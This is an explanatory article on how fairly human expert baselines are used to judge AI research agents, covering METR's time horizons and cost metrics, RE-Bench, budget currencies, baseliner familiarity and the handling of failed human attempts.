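# How fair are the human baselines used to judge AI research agents?

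## What a human baseline is, and what makes a comparison fair

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, launch experiments, read the results and act on them. Evaluators want to know how well such agents do the work of machine-learning researchers, but a raw score is rarely enough to tell. Making a training script run 30% faster is impressive if experts manage 10% and poor if they manage 60%. So evaluators give the same tasks to skilled people, called *baseliners*, and compare the agent's results with their scores or times, which are the *human baseline*.

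Good baselines take a lot of labour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Perhaps for that reason, baselines are uncommon. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build and improve AI agents, describes non-AI baselines as rare among benchmarks of its kind. But baselines can affect important safety decisions. Kwa and colleagues point out that many leading developers have committed to measuring specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. Human expert performance is an obvious threshold for those decisions.

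### The parts of a research-agent benchmark

A benchmark is a collection of tasks. In HCAST, the suite of software tasks that supplies many of METR's baselines, a task has written instructions, some starter resources (code, data, documentation) and a scoring function, which is a program that marks the result without a human judge. The resources for research tasks often include a starting solution, which is a working but unimpressive answer, such as a slow script, that the competitor has to improve. Automatic scoring makes it easy to mark a person and an agent by the same rule, but it leaves out many parts of research that nobody knows how to reduce to a number. Kwa and colleagues list automatic scoring first among the ways their tasks differ from real ones.

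The model attempts the task through a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a budget. In the main experiments of *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, the harness let GPT-5 call tools until it ran out of budget or submitted a final answer. The tools included literature search and web search because a human researcher would have them too.

Harnesses differ a great deal. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical machine-learning tasks, ran the same model, Qwen3.8 Flash, in four of them, with the same 15 tasks and 12-hour limit. One harness instructed the model to change one thing at a time and keep only what helped, while two others searched a branching tree of candidate solutions. Apart from luck, any gap between scores in such a test comes from the harness. A comparison of people with "AI" is therefore always a comparison with one model in one harness, and a poorly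 designed harness can make a capable model look weak.

The budget usually has several parts. ResearchGym allowed $10 of model usage and 12 hours of elapsed time. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, allowed 40 hours of computing on a graphics processor (GPU) and 120 hours of elapsed time. Agents may not use all of their budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents had limits on tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for), outside computing and time, and both finished with more than half of their model usage allowance unused.

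### Score curves and the three uses of human results

Because results depend on how much a competitor spends, a single score gives limited information about ability. METR (2026), in a July post reviewing ways to measure agents, instead starts with two functions, $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$, which give the agent's and the person's scores after each spends $x$. Spending can be measured in hours, tokens or money, as long as both sides use the same unit. Each function is a *score curve*. If the agent's curve starts higher and the person's curve later overtakes it, the budget at which they meet is the *crossover*. There may be no crossover, since an agent could be ahead at every budget.

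Human data enter a benchmark in three ways, and all of them are readings of these curves.

**The human score at the same budget.** The evaluator fixes a budget $x$ and compares the agent's score $s_A(x)$ with the human score $s_H(x)$. For AppSci-Bench, two people who had not written the task attempted each one, with a soft limit of four hours and conditions as close to the agent's as the researchers could make them. The agent scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either. Two people per task is a small sample. The people could also use Claude Code, a coding assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the agent in the comparison ran on. So the baseline is a person plus the model, and the gap measures what a person adds to the model. In other comparisons the tasks match but the budgets are less clear. On PaperBench, where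 the job is to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% against 41% for people on a matched subset of tasks, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

An evaluator can fix a score $\bar{s}$ and measure the time people need to first reach it, $s_H^{-1}(\bar{s})$. METR's time horizon uses this approach to measure the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds on half its attempts. The approach also works for people who have AI help. In the pilot experiment behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that adapts an existing model to new data), using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved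 in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

Some evaluators estimate how long a task would take a person instead of measuring it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, on research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks estimated at four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so an error in an estimate could put a task in the wrong group.

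One kind of human baseline is a **pass mark**. The evaluator lets people work for a set time, turns their result into a fixed *reference score*, and counts an agent as passing if it does at least as well. METR gives the example of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which lists AI research tasks with the score a person reached after, say, 8 or 40 hours. A pass mark is cheap because it needs human results for only one time limit, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that barely passes from one that doubles the reference score. The agent also doesn't have to spend the same amount as the person. METR notes that equal spending is a natural choice because it makes results easier to read, but evaluators can choose otherwise.

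### RE-Bench

The best-known comparison of agents with human experts on research work is RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues released in 2024. The description that follows draws on METR's time-horizon paper, METR's 2026 writing and a Stanford University summary, not on the original RE-Bench paper, so details such as how much the experts earned are unchecked.

RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Two reward speed, one in making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour and the other in writing a kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) that computes running totals over a hundred billion inputs. In three tasks the score depends on a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. These tasks are to repair a language model whose embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) are in the wrong order, to build a text-prediction model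 from a short list of permitted components, and to predict the best settings for a large training run from experiments at least fifty times smaller. The other two reward success rates, in turning the old model GPT-2 into a usable chatbot and in getting GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems.

METR rates every task at eight hours of human work, which is the time limit baseliners were given rather than a measurement of how long the tasks take. They were told to get the best score they could in that time. To set the pass mark, Kwa and colleagues averaged the scores from human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. Because the mark is an average, some of those experts must have scored below it, unless they all scored the same. An agent that passes has done about as well as a typical expert in a working day, which is a lower bar than matching the best expert. However, the baseliners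 had AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have made the human scores too high.

RE-Bench is best known for the crossover between AI and human scores as the time limit grows. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the top AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but that people outscored the systems two to one at 32 hours. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) likens the pattern to the tortoise and the hare. METR's July post also draws the agent's curve flattening sooner than the human's. It describes this as a fair picture of "most tasks today" but adds that this could change.

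A ratio like "four times" depends on where the scale has its zero, and several RE-Bench tasks use logarithms of time or loss, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. If each person had a limit of eight hours, a human score at 32 hours cannot come from one continuous run. It presumably combines several, and the way it combines them affects how high the human curve rises. The AI systems also date from 2024. The title of a 2026 paper by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and goes on to call those capabilities harder to measure.

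### Fair with respect to what?

People who compare AI agents with human experts may want to know who is more skilled given the same time, tools and information, who can produce a given result for less money, or who gets further with a large budget. A design that is fair for one of these questions can be badly unfair for another.

An invented task shows how they differ. An agent and an expert each have to speed up a script that takes 100 minutes to run. The agent costs $10 an hour and the expert $100. Both use the same machine, and these rates exclude its cost.

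| Hours of work | Running time after the agent's work | Running time after the expert's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 8 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 80 | 38 minutes | 25 minutes |

The same results give a different answer to each of the three questions. Over a working day under equal conditions, the agent and the expert tie, as both get the script down to 40 minutes. For anyone who just wants a 40-minute script, the agent is the better choice because it costs $80 and the expert costs $800. If money and time are unlimited, the expert is clearly better, because the expert is still finding improvements while the agent has almost stopped making progress.

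The answers also shift with details of the comparison that look minor, even when the agent and the expert work exactly as before. In a one-hour test the agent would seem far more skilled. If the target were 30 minutes instead of 40, the agent would have no finite cost, because, as METR points out, the cost of a fixed score is finite only for a system that can reach that score, and the agent never gets to 30. The crossover falls at eight hours, but if we measure money instead of time, it lies somewhere above $800, because $800 buys 80 hours of the agent, which gets to 38 minutes, and only eight hours of the expert, who gets to 40.

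The AI Index's summary of RE-Bench also mixes these comparisons. The agents' lead at two hours is a comparison at equal time. Stanford HAI adds that agents already matched the experts on some tasks, such as writing kernels in Triton (a programming language for graphics processors), while working faster and at lower cost, which is a comparison of price. The experts' lead at 32 hours is only weak evidence about how the two compare when budgets are plentiful, because 32 hours is four working days and research projects run for months.

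Whether baseliners should have AI assistants depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the aim is to measure human skill, assistants would distort the result. But if a laboratory wants to know whether an autonomous agent would do better than its present staff, who use assistants all day, a baseline without assistants would underestimate the staff. The purpose also determines whether it is fair to run fifty copies of an agent at once. Doing so wouldn't show whether the agent is a better researcher than one person, but it may be exactly what a company with enough money would do.

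If evaluators don't name the question a comparison is meant to answer before they collect scores, anyone who dislikes the result can say that it answered a different question. Naming the question doesn't make every flaw acceptable, though. If a competitor has already seen the solution, or if random variation in the score is mistaken for progress, the result misleads readers whether they care about skill, price or reach.

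The conclusions a human baseline can support depend on several design choices. The budget's size and contents matter, as do the baseliners' expertise and how much preparation they had for the task compared with the agent. Pay affects how hard people try and when they give up. The number of attempts also matters, because the best of several tries will usually beat a single one.

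## What counts as an equal budget

To give a person and an agent the same budget, an evaluator must choose a unit. Four are in common use. *Clock hours* measure the time from start to finish. *Computing time* is the time graphics processors spend on a competitor's experiments. *Tokens* measure the text a model reads and writes, and *money* measures the price of everything used, including human labour.

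People and agents use time, money, tokens and compute in very different proportions. An expert costs more per hour than an agent, but needs no tokens and leaves the processor idle while thinking. An agent uses millions of tokens and can keep a processor busy all night. Budgets that match on one of these resources will therefore rarely match on the other three.

### An example with prices

Suppose an expert and an agent each try to speed up a training script on one graphics processor. The expert's time costs $150 an hour, the rate METR (2026) used to price human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent's tokens cost $5 per million read and $25 per million written, the prices that the trade publication R&D World gives for Claude Opus 5.

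The other numbers are invented. The processor costs $4 an hour. The expert uses it half the time, while the agent uses it all the time and also reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 every hour. The expert then costs $152 an hour and the agent $14.

In an eight-hour day, the expert uses four GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and no tokens, and costs $1,216. The table shows what the agent uses when its budget matches the expert's on one measure at a time.

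| Matching currency | Agent's clock hours | Agent's GPU-hours | Agent's tokens | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock hours | 8 | 8 | 9.6 million | $112 |
| Computing time | 4 | 4 | 4.8 million | $56 |
| Money | 87 | 87 | 104 million | $1,216 |

The table has no row for equal tokens because the expert uses none, and an agent can't do anything without them. With equal clock hours, the agent has less than a tenth of the expert's money. With equal money, the agent has almost eleven working days, while the expert has one. If the agent's score is still rising after eight hours, the choice of row could decide who wins.

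An agent and an expert can work for the same time at a similar cost and still use very different amounts of computing. METR gave its agents 32 GPUs for the speedrun. If the agent in the example kept that many busy for eight hours, it would cost $1,104, close to the expert's $1,216 for the same time, but it would use 256 GPU-hours, 64 times as many as the expert. METR's real runs cost up to $10,000 each over five days, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of them. The two human contributors METR interviewed used so little computing that METR left it out of their costs.

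GPU-hour budgets also differ in how they count time and whether experiments can run in parallel. *TasteVal* counts only the time the GPU is working, so competitors can think for as long as they like without using up their budget. Each competitor has one GPU and runs one experiment at a time. Forty GPUs running for one hour would supply the same 40 GPU-hours, but the competitor could not learn from one experiment before designing the next. TasteVal does not limit the model's tokens, and its best model cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

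Token counts don't even compare well between two models. In a test on a narrow language task, R&D World found that Opus 5 cost 21% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the same material at its cheapest setting, and 80% more at high effort. Each token that Opus 5 wrote was cheaper, but it wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many. (The testers had tuned their instructions on Sol, which may have helped it.)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the part AI plays in its own development, compares human researchers with AI agents but gives their budgets in different units. The research problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the score was the share of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one that each group recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, with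 about $18,000 of computing.

If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours. At $150 an hour, the researchers' labour would have cost $12,000, and the agents had only about one and a half times as much money. That leaves out the researchers' computing, for which Anthropic gives no figure. Nobody knows how much the two researchers would have recovered in ten weeks.

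METR prefers to measure budgets in money, including the cost of experiments, because a laboratory choosing between staff and agents pays for both in money. Evaluators can convert the result back into human hours at an assumed wage. METR admits that this is awkward when much of the spending went on experiments, since that spending must then be converted into hours too.

### METR's list of metrics

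METR's July 2026 post builds its metrics from the score curves, $s_A(x)$ for the agent and $s_H(x)$ for the human. The inverse $s^{-1}(\bar{s})$ is the least that a competitor must spend to reach the score $\bar{s}$. A bar over a letter means that the evaluator has fixed its value. These five metrics are the most relevant to human baselines:

| Metric | Formula | Human data it needs | When it breaks down |
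|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed expenditure | $s_A(\bar{x})$ | None for the agent alone; $s_H(\bar{x})$ for a comparison | Both sides reach the top of the scale |
| Binary time horizon | Pass if $s_A(\bar{x}_A) \geq \bar{s}$, on a task of length $s_H^{-1}(\bar{s})$ | The time people need to reach one score, for each task | The agent passes nearly every task, so there is no length at which it passes half |
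| Continuous time horizon | $s_H^{-1}(s_A(\bar{x}_A))$ | The whole human curve | The agent scores higher than any person did |
| Human-matching expenditure, or expenditure horizon | $\sup\{x \geq 0 : s_A(x) \geq s_H(x)\}$ | The human curve up to the crossover, in the agent's currency | The agent wins at every budget |
| Human-relative cost at a fixed score | $s_H^{-1}(\bar{s}) \,/\, s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$ | The human cost of reaching one score | One side never reaches $\bar{s}$ |

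The symbol "sup" picks out the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats the person.

The metrics score the invented script from the previous section differently. The agent and the expert tie on it at 40 minutes after eight hours. If the evaluator sets the reference score at 40 minutes, the binary time horizon treats the script as an eight-hour task, which the agent passes. Suppose the agent instead runs for 80 hours and reaches 38 minutes, which would have taken the expert 11 hours. The continuous time horizon is then 11 hours, while the binary version records the same pass as before.

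Human-relative cost depends heavily on the target. At 40 minutes it is 10, because the agent and the expert take equally long and the expert costs ten times as much per hour. At 55 minutes, which the agent reaches in one hour and the expert might reach in five, it is 50. At 38 minutes it drops to about 1.4. METR notes that the ratio is the same at every score only if the agent's curve is the human curve with all costs multiplied by one number. Otherwise, an evaluator who picks an easy target will report a large advantage for the agent.

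The binary version needs less human data, but METR considers the continuous one much more efficient statistically. Binary scoring still suits tasks on which human progress comes in sudden steps, because the rest of the curve adds little information.

Human-matching expenditure will have no finite value if agents come to win at every budget, which METR expects to happen eventually. Even before then, once an agent beats the best baseliner, the continuous time horizon will depend on a guess about how the human curve continues. Human-relative cost will still work for scores that people have reached, but it cannot measure how much further an agent goes.

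Metrics in money are also wrong if the assumed price of human progress is wrong. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated the human-matching expenditure of Claude Opus 4.8 at $120 when it assumed people pay $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and at $14,400 when it assumed they pay $10,000.

### Deadlines change how people work

An evaluator can plot score against spending by recording the score throughout a single long attempt, or by running separate attempts with different spending limits and connecting their final scores. METR warns that the two curves are comparable only if competitors respond to what has already happened and not to what they expect, such as a deadline or a scoring rule.

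People plan around their deadline. An expert with eight hours to speed up a script may spend the first two reading the code and measuring where the time goes, and have no improvement to show by then. With only two hours, the same expert would make the obvious changes and submit. If the evaluator takes the two-hour score from the eight-hour attempt, experts will look worse at two hours than they are. Assuming experts plan sensibly, a part-way score is a minimum for what they could have scored with that deadline.

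RE-Bench's human baseliners worked to an eight-hour limit. If their two-hour scores came from the early part of those attempts, the agents' fourfold lead at that point may be partly due to the people pacing themselves for eight hours.

TasteVal deliberately uses scores from partway through a run. To compare two runs, the evaluators find when the stronger one first reached the weaker one's final score. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the expert finished with after 40, its compute multiplier is 2. But the model was working towards a 40-hour limit, and it might have reached the expert's score sooner if that had been its goal. The multiplier therefore probably understates the lead of whichever side is ahead.

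The scoring rule matters for similar reasons. A competitor marked on the best of several submissions can still take risks in the last hour, while one marked on the final state of the code should stop taking them earlier. METR thinks evaluators should ideally tell both people and agents their budget and scoring rule, but says the size of the effect in practice is unclear.

Measuring how time limits affect people would be expensive. Separate attempts with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours take 63 hours in total, about twice as long as one 32-hour attempt scored along the way. Each attempt also needs a different person, because someone who has done the task once knows too much to do it again. Agents are easier to test, since each run can start with no memory of earlier ones. However, an agent may not use its whole budget. METR's software for the speedrun had to nudge agents to carry on because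 they often said they were finished before they had tried very hard.

### Hour-equivalents in developers' reports

AI developers often turn human results into a number of hours. METR treats the human marks for Claude Opus 5 as scores that people reached in a set time, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has a looser heading for them, "hours of human effort equivalent". It includes these tasks:

| Task | Human mark | Claude Opus 5 |
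|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 449× |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | Below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.68 |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | Over 4× = 4–8 hours | 69× |
| The same, starting from optimised code | Over 4× = 4–8 hours | 14× |
| Train a four-legged robot | Over 12 = 4 hours | 31.3 |
| Write a compiler for a new language | 90% of tests = 40 hours | 81% |

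Anthropic described the same suite in more detail for its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, and there the hour equivalents are estimates. It writes "We estimate" before the one-hour and eight-hour marks for the kernel, and calls the 40 hours for the compiler an estimate. Experts did write reference solutions for most of the tasks, and the 4× mark for language-model training comes from one of these. But in the task descriptions in the two cards, Anthropic doesn't say how many people attempted each task, whether anybody timed them, what tools they had or what they earned. Nor does it give the model's budget, apart from a "limited training budget" for the robot. Readers can therefore tell that Opus 5 passed a mark, but not whether it used more or fewer resources than a person would have.

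The kernel marks imply that human speed-ups rise steeply at first and then nearly level off, from 4× at one hour to 200× at eight and 300× at forty. Opus 5's best result, 449×, is above the highest mark. If people kept adding speed at the rate implied between 8 and 40 hours, they would need about 88 hours to match it. If every fivefold increase in time instead kept multiplying the speed-up by 1.5, they would need about 200 hours. They might also never match it. The continuous time horizon therefore has no reliable value here, and one more timed human result at 100 hours would be more useful than further curve fitting.

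In the harder version of the language-model training task, the model starts from reference code that somebody has already optimised, yet the human baseline is still a 4× gain in four to eight hours. A person should need longer to find another fourfold gain once the easy ones are gone. Anthropic doesn't explain why the hours stayed the same. If four to eight hours is too low, Opus 5's 14× is more impressive than it looks in the table.

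*When AI builds itself* gives the best-known number of this kind. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× by April 2026. Anthropic writes that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. The essay doesn't give a source for the human figure. The task and the numbers match the training task in the system cards, so the figure most likely comes from the expert's reference solution and an estimate of the hours needed.

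Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. It still considers the comparison with a person like for like because the task is the same. But the human figure is the time needed to reach a fixed score of 4×, while the model's figure is a score of 52× with no stated time or cost. The essay doesn't show what score a person would reach in 40 hours. It also doesn't show how quickly Mythos Preview reached 4×, which is needed to calculate human-relative cost. The evidence does support the weaker claim that the model far exceeded a score that would take an expert about a working day to reach, if that estimate is right.

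Opus 5 exceeds the top human marks on all but two tasks in the suite, and Anthropic says it no longer relies on these tasks to assess whether a model crosses its safety threshold for AI research.

### What agents cost as tasks get longer

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked how much agents working at the limit of their abilities cost compared with people. He had asked METR for the cost of its time-horizon tests. METR told him that its total spending would be misleading because it aims to find each model's best performance, whatever the cost, and so runs the model until its performance stops improving, often well past that point.

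Ord therefore worked from a chart METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the length of task a human or an agent can manage against the money spent. The human line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Every agent's curve eventually flattens, and further spending hardly lengthens the tasks it can do.

Ord divides an agent's cost for a task by the hours a person would need to do it. This hourly cost is lowest at what he calls the agent's *sweet spot*. Beyond it, the agent's costs grow faster than the length of the tasks. He also marks a *saturation point*, where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks the agent can complete by only 1%. He admits the 10% is somewhat arbitrary.

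At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. The human software engineer cost $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. An evaluator would therefore find GPT-5 about nine times cheaper than the engineer on 45-minute tasks but no cheaper on two-hour tasks.

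Counting failures reduces the saving further. An agent succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon, so each success would take two attempts on average if every retry had the same chance of success and checking cost nothing. GPT-5's $120 would become $240, twice the engineer's price. In practice an agent may fail the same task repeatedly, which would make the true cost higher.

Ord calls his evidence moderate and lists its weaknesses. The prices for OpenAI's models seem to be estimates based on an older model, and he suspects the true prices are several times lower, which could put o3 back below the human price. Some curves turn upward at the end because certain models don't give their answers until then, which makes it hard to tell where the curves flatten. The chart also covers only a handful of models, none newer than GPT-5.

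Ord notes that the straightness of the human line is unsurprising, because METR measures the length of a task by the time people take to do it. The line covers different tasks that people finished, rather than one person's continued work on the same task, so it is no evidence that experts go on improving a single result in proportion to the money spent on them.

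## Who the human experts are, what they know and how they are paid

How much an expert gets done in an hour depends on what they already know, though the comparisons so far treat an hour of expert work as a standard unit. *General expertise* is what a competent engineer brings to any job, such as programming, statistics and a sense of when a training run has gone wrong. *Subfield knowledge* is narrower. Someone who has spent two years writing GPU kernels knows which tricks usually work, but a specialist in fine-tuning chatbots may not. *Familiarity* is knowledge of one codebase and its tools, which people mostly get by working in it.

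Kwa and colleagues give the example of a bug in a software package. The person who maintains the package remembers similar bugs and can guess the cause, knows where to look, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. An equally good engineer from outside has none of this knowledge.

An agent gets a lot of general expertise from training, along with knowledge of popular tools and some knowledge of almost every subfield that people write about publicly. It doesn't know a company's private code and has to learn it during the task, as a newcomer would. If a benchmark's code or solutions are public, however, the model may have trained on them, so METR keeps most HCAST tasks unpublished.

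People's knowledge is patchier than that of AI agents. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic between machines). On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Time spent in these ways has little to do with how good someone is at the work itself.

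Evaluators can choose how familiar their baseliners are with the task. *CaP-X* (2026), a robotics benchmark, is at the high end, because seven of the paper's authors wrote the human baseline. Each had at least two years' experience of programming robots, and they refined their code over many rounds until it succeeded 88.5% of the time. The researchers treat that as close to the best that hand-written code can do, which is a sensible use of people who know the system so well. TasteVal is in between and pays its experts to prepare. METR's baseliners are close to the low end.

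### METR's baseliners

METR's baseliners are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. On average they have about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top hundred universities. They start without any knowledge specific to the task, and Becker (2025), in the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, likens them to a skilled engineer in the first day or week of a job. The tasks are meant to need little such knowledge, but Kwa and colleagues think the lack of context may still have lengthened the baseliners' measured times. They also think the baseliners are more skilled than the average software engineer, which would have shortened those times.

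Contractors made 558 of the more than 800 attempts behind METR's time horizons. METR's own employees made the other 249, on tasks that take less than a minute. Of the 169 tasks, 148 have times from human attempts. Researchers estimated the length of the other 21, all from HCAST, using evidence such as similar tasks and test runs that hadn't followed the baseline rules.

Missing human times are a bigger problem for long tasks, which matter most for judging strong agents. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, reportedly includes measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If so, the task lengths used to rate the best agents are mostly researchers' estimates.

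These time estimates can be too long or too short. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of consulting, banking and legal work, 96 tasks were completed from scratch by experts who had no part in writing or reviewing them. The task writers had estimated an average of 1.70 hours per task, about a quarter more than the 1.37 hours the experts took on average.

METR found the opposite when it checked SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with estimated repair times. Four of its baseliners each tried a bug from the "under 15 minutes" group and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, compared with the 4 minutes METR would have assumed from the label. On two bugs from the one-to-four-hour group, baseliners took between two and three hours, close to the two hours assumed.

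The SWE-bench time estimates were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which METR's baseliners had not done. The estimates may therefore have been accurate for such an engineer but too short for the baseliners.

### The pull-request experiment

METR tested the effect of familiarity more directly on its own code. It took five issues (reported bugs or requested changes) from an internal repository, all recent enough that no model could have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two jobs, so METR split it in two. The code's maintainers had recorded how long they took to resolve the issues, and METR asked outside contractors to attempt the same work. It also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 between 5 and 12 times each on every issue.

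Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A solution scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if they had only small quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
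| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part one | 235 min | no result | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part two | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | no result | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as maintainers. The true gap may be larger, because the contractor on issue 8, which has the smallest ratio, produced a solution that still needed changes.

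The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. On METR's other tasks, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should nearly always succeed at a five-minute task and usually fail at a 90-minute one. Issue 11, which required adding simple comments to ten Python files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and the contractor over an hour and a half. No model completed it in about 30 runs, which is unsurprising if we go by the contractor's time. The evidence is thin, though, because only four issues have contractor times and o1 did well on two of them.

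Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools and techniques, and they asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data and experiments). The agents consistently knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase. Grading also required familiarity. Maintainers' scores for the same work correlated at 88–91%, while contractors' correlated at only 50–60%.

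The multiples may not hold for longer tasks. On the four issues that both groups attempted, maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes, and contractors took about 65 to 95 minutes longer on each. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the repository than general slowness. The SWE-bench check supports this explanation, since baseliners took about eight times the assumed time on short bugs but only 10% more than assumed on long ones. The 235-minute job would have been the best test, but it has no contractor time.

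This makes "a four-hour task" ambiguous. In METR's results it means a task that takes a skilled newcomer four hours. If the ratios from the experiment hold, a maintainer would need between 13 and 48 minutes. If newcomers instead lose a fixed 80 minutes, the average in the experiment, a maintainer would need about two hours and 40 minutes. So a laboratory can't treat a four-hour time horizon as half a day of its own researchers' work. Kwa and colleagues themselves suggest that time horizons correspond better to the labour of someone with little context.

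The choice of baseliner has less effect on the trend over time. If all the human times were shorter by the same factor, every model's horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, with maintainers as the baseline, models would reach any given horizon roughly 1.3 to 2.4 years later, or less if progress has sped up.

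### What happens to failed attempts

Of the 558 contractor attempts, 286 (51%) succeeded. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues report the same 286 successes out of about 460 HCAST attempts, or 62%. The difference may come from RE-Bench attempts, which aimed for the best score and had no target. METR ignores the failures when it sets the length of a task. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ times) because human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than an ordinary average.

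Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 6 and 7 hours, and two quit after 10. The task's official length is

$$\sqrt{6 \times 7} \approx 6.5 \text{ hours},$$

but the four people worked for 33 hours and produced two solutions, which is 16.5 hours per success. An employer who paid all four would care about the second number. It also has a statistical meaning: if everyone has the same chance of finishing in each further hour of work, 16.5 hours is the usual estimate of the average time needed. That assumes the people who quit would have got there eventually, which may be false.

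Dropping failures therefore makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and makes an agent that solves them look less capable. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the bias is worst on long tasks, where baseliners often succeed less than half the time. Dropping failures also treats the two sides unevenly, because an agent's failures lower its success rate, while a person's failures are left out of the estimate of the task's length.

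They drop failed attempts partly for a practical reason, since measuring how people's chance of success rises with time would take many more attempts on every task. They also argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise for their task, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. If a web developer fails a cybersecurity task, the person was badly matched to the task, and dropping the failure is reasonable. The way PaperBench, the benchmark of paper replication, assigns people to papers matters for the same reason. But if people fail because a task depends on a lucky guess, an agent faces the same difficulty and the failures ought to count.

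METR also measured people the way it measures models, by finding the task length at which they succeed half the time. The result was about an hour and a half. METR had expected about eight hours, because it paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the lower figure artificial and blame their payment scheme for much of the gap. Still, the same attempts by the same people could give a time horizon of either 1.5 or 8 hours, depending on how evaluators treat failures.

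*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, avoids the problem by having people revise their work if a senior expert finds it inadequate, and adding the revision time to their total. When two people's times differ by more than a factor of 1.3, a third person also does the task. Requiring revisions would be harder with research tasks, because someone who has run out of ideas for speeding up a kernel may never reach the target, while a spreadsheet with mistakes can be fixed in another hour.

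### Pay and effort

METR's baseliners got a bonus for completing a task and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues' appendix on baselines doesn't give an hourly rate or explain how METR found its contractors, and refers readers to the HCAST paper for more. Elsewhere in the paper, METR compares the costs of people and agents using a rate of $143.61 an hour, which is a Google engineer's average salary divided by 2,000 working hours.

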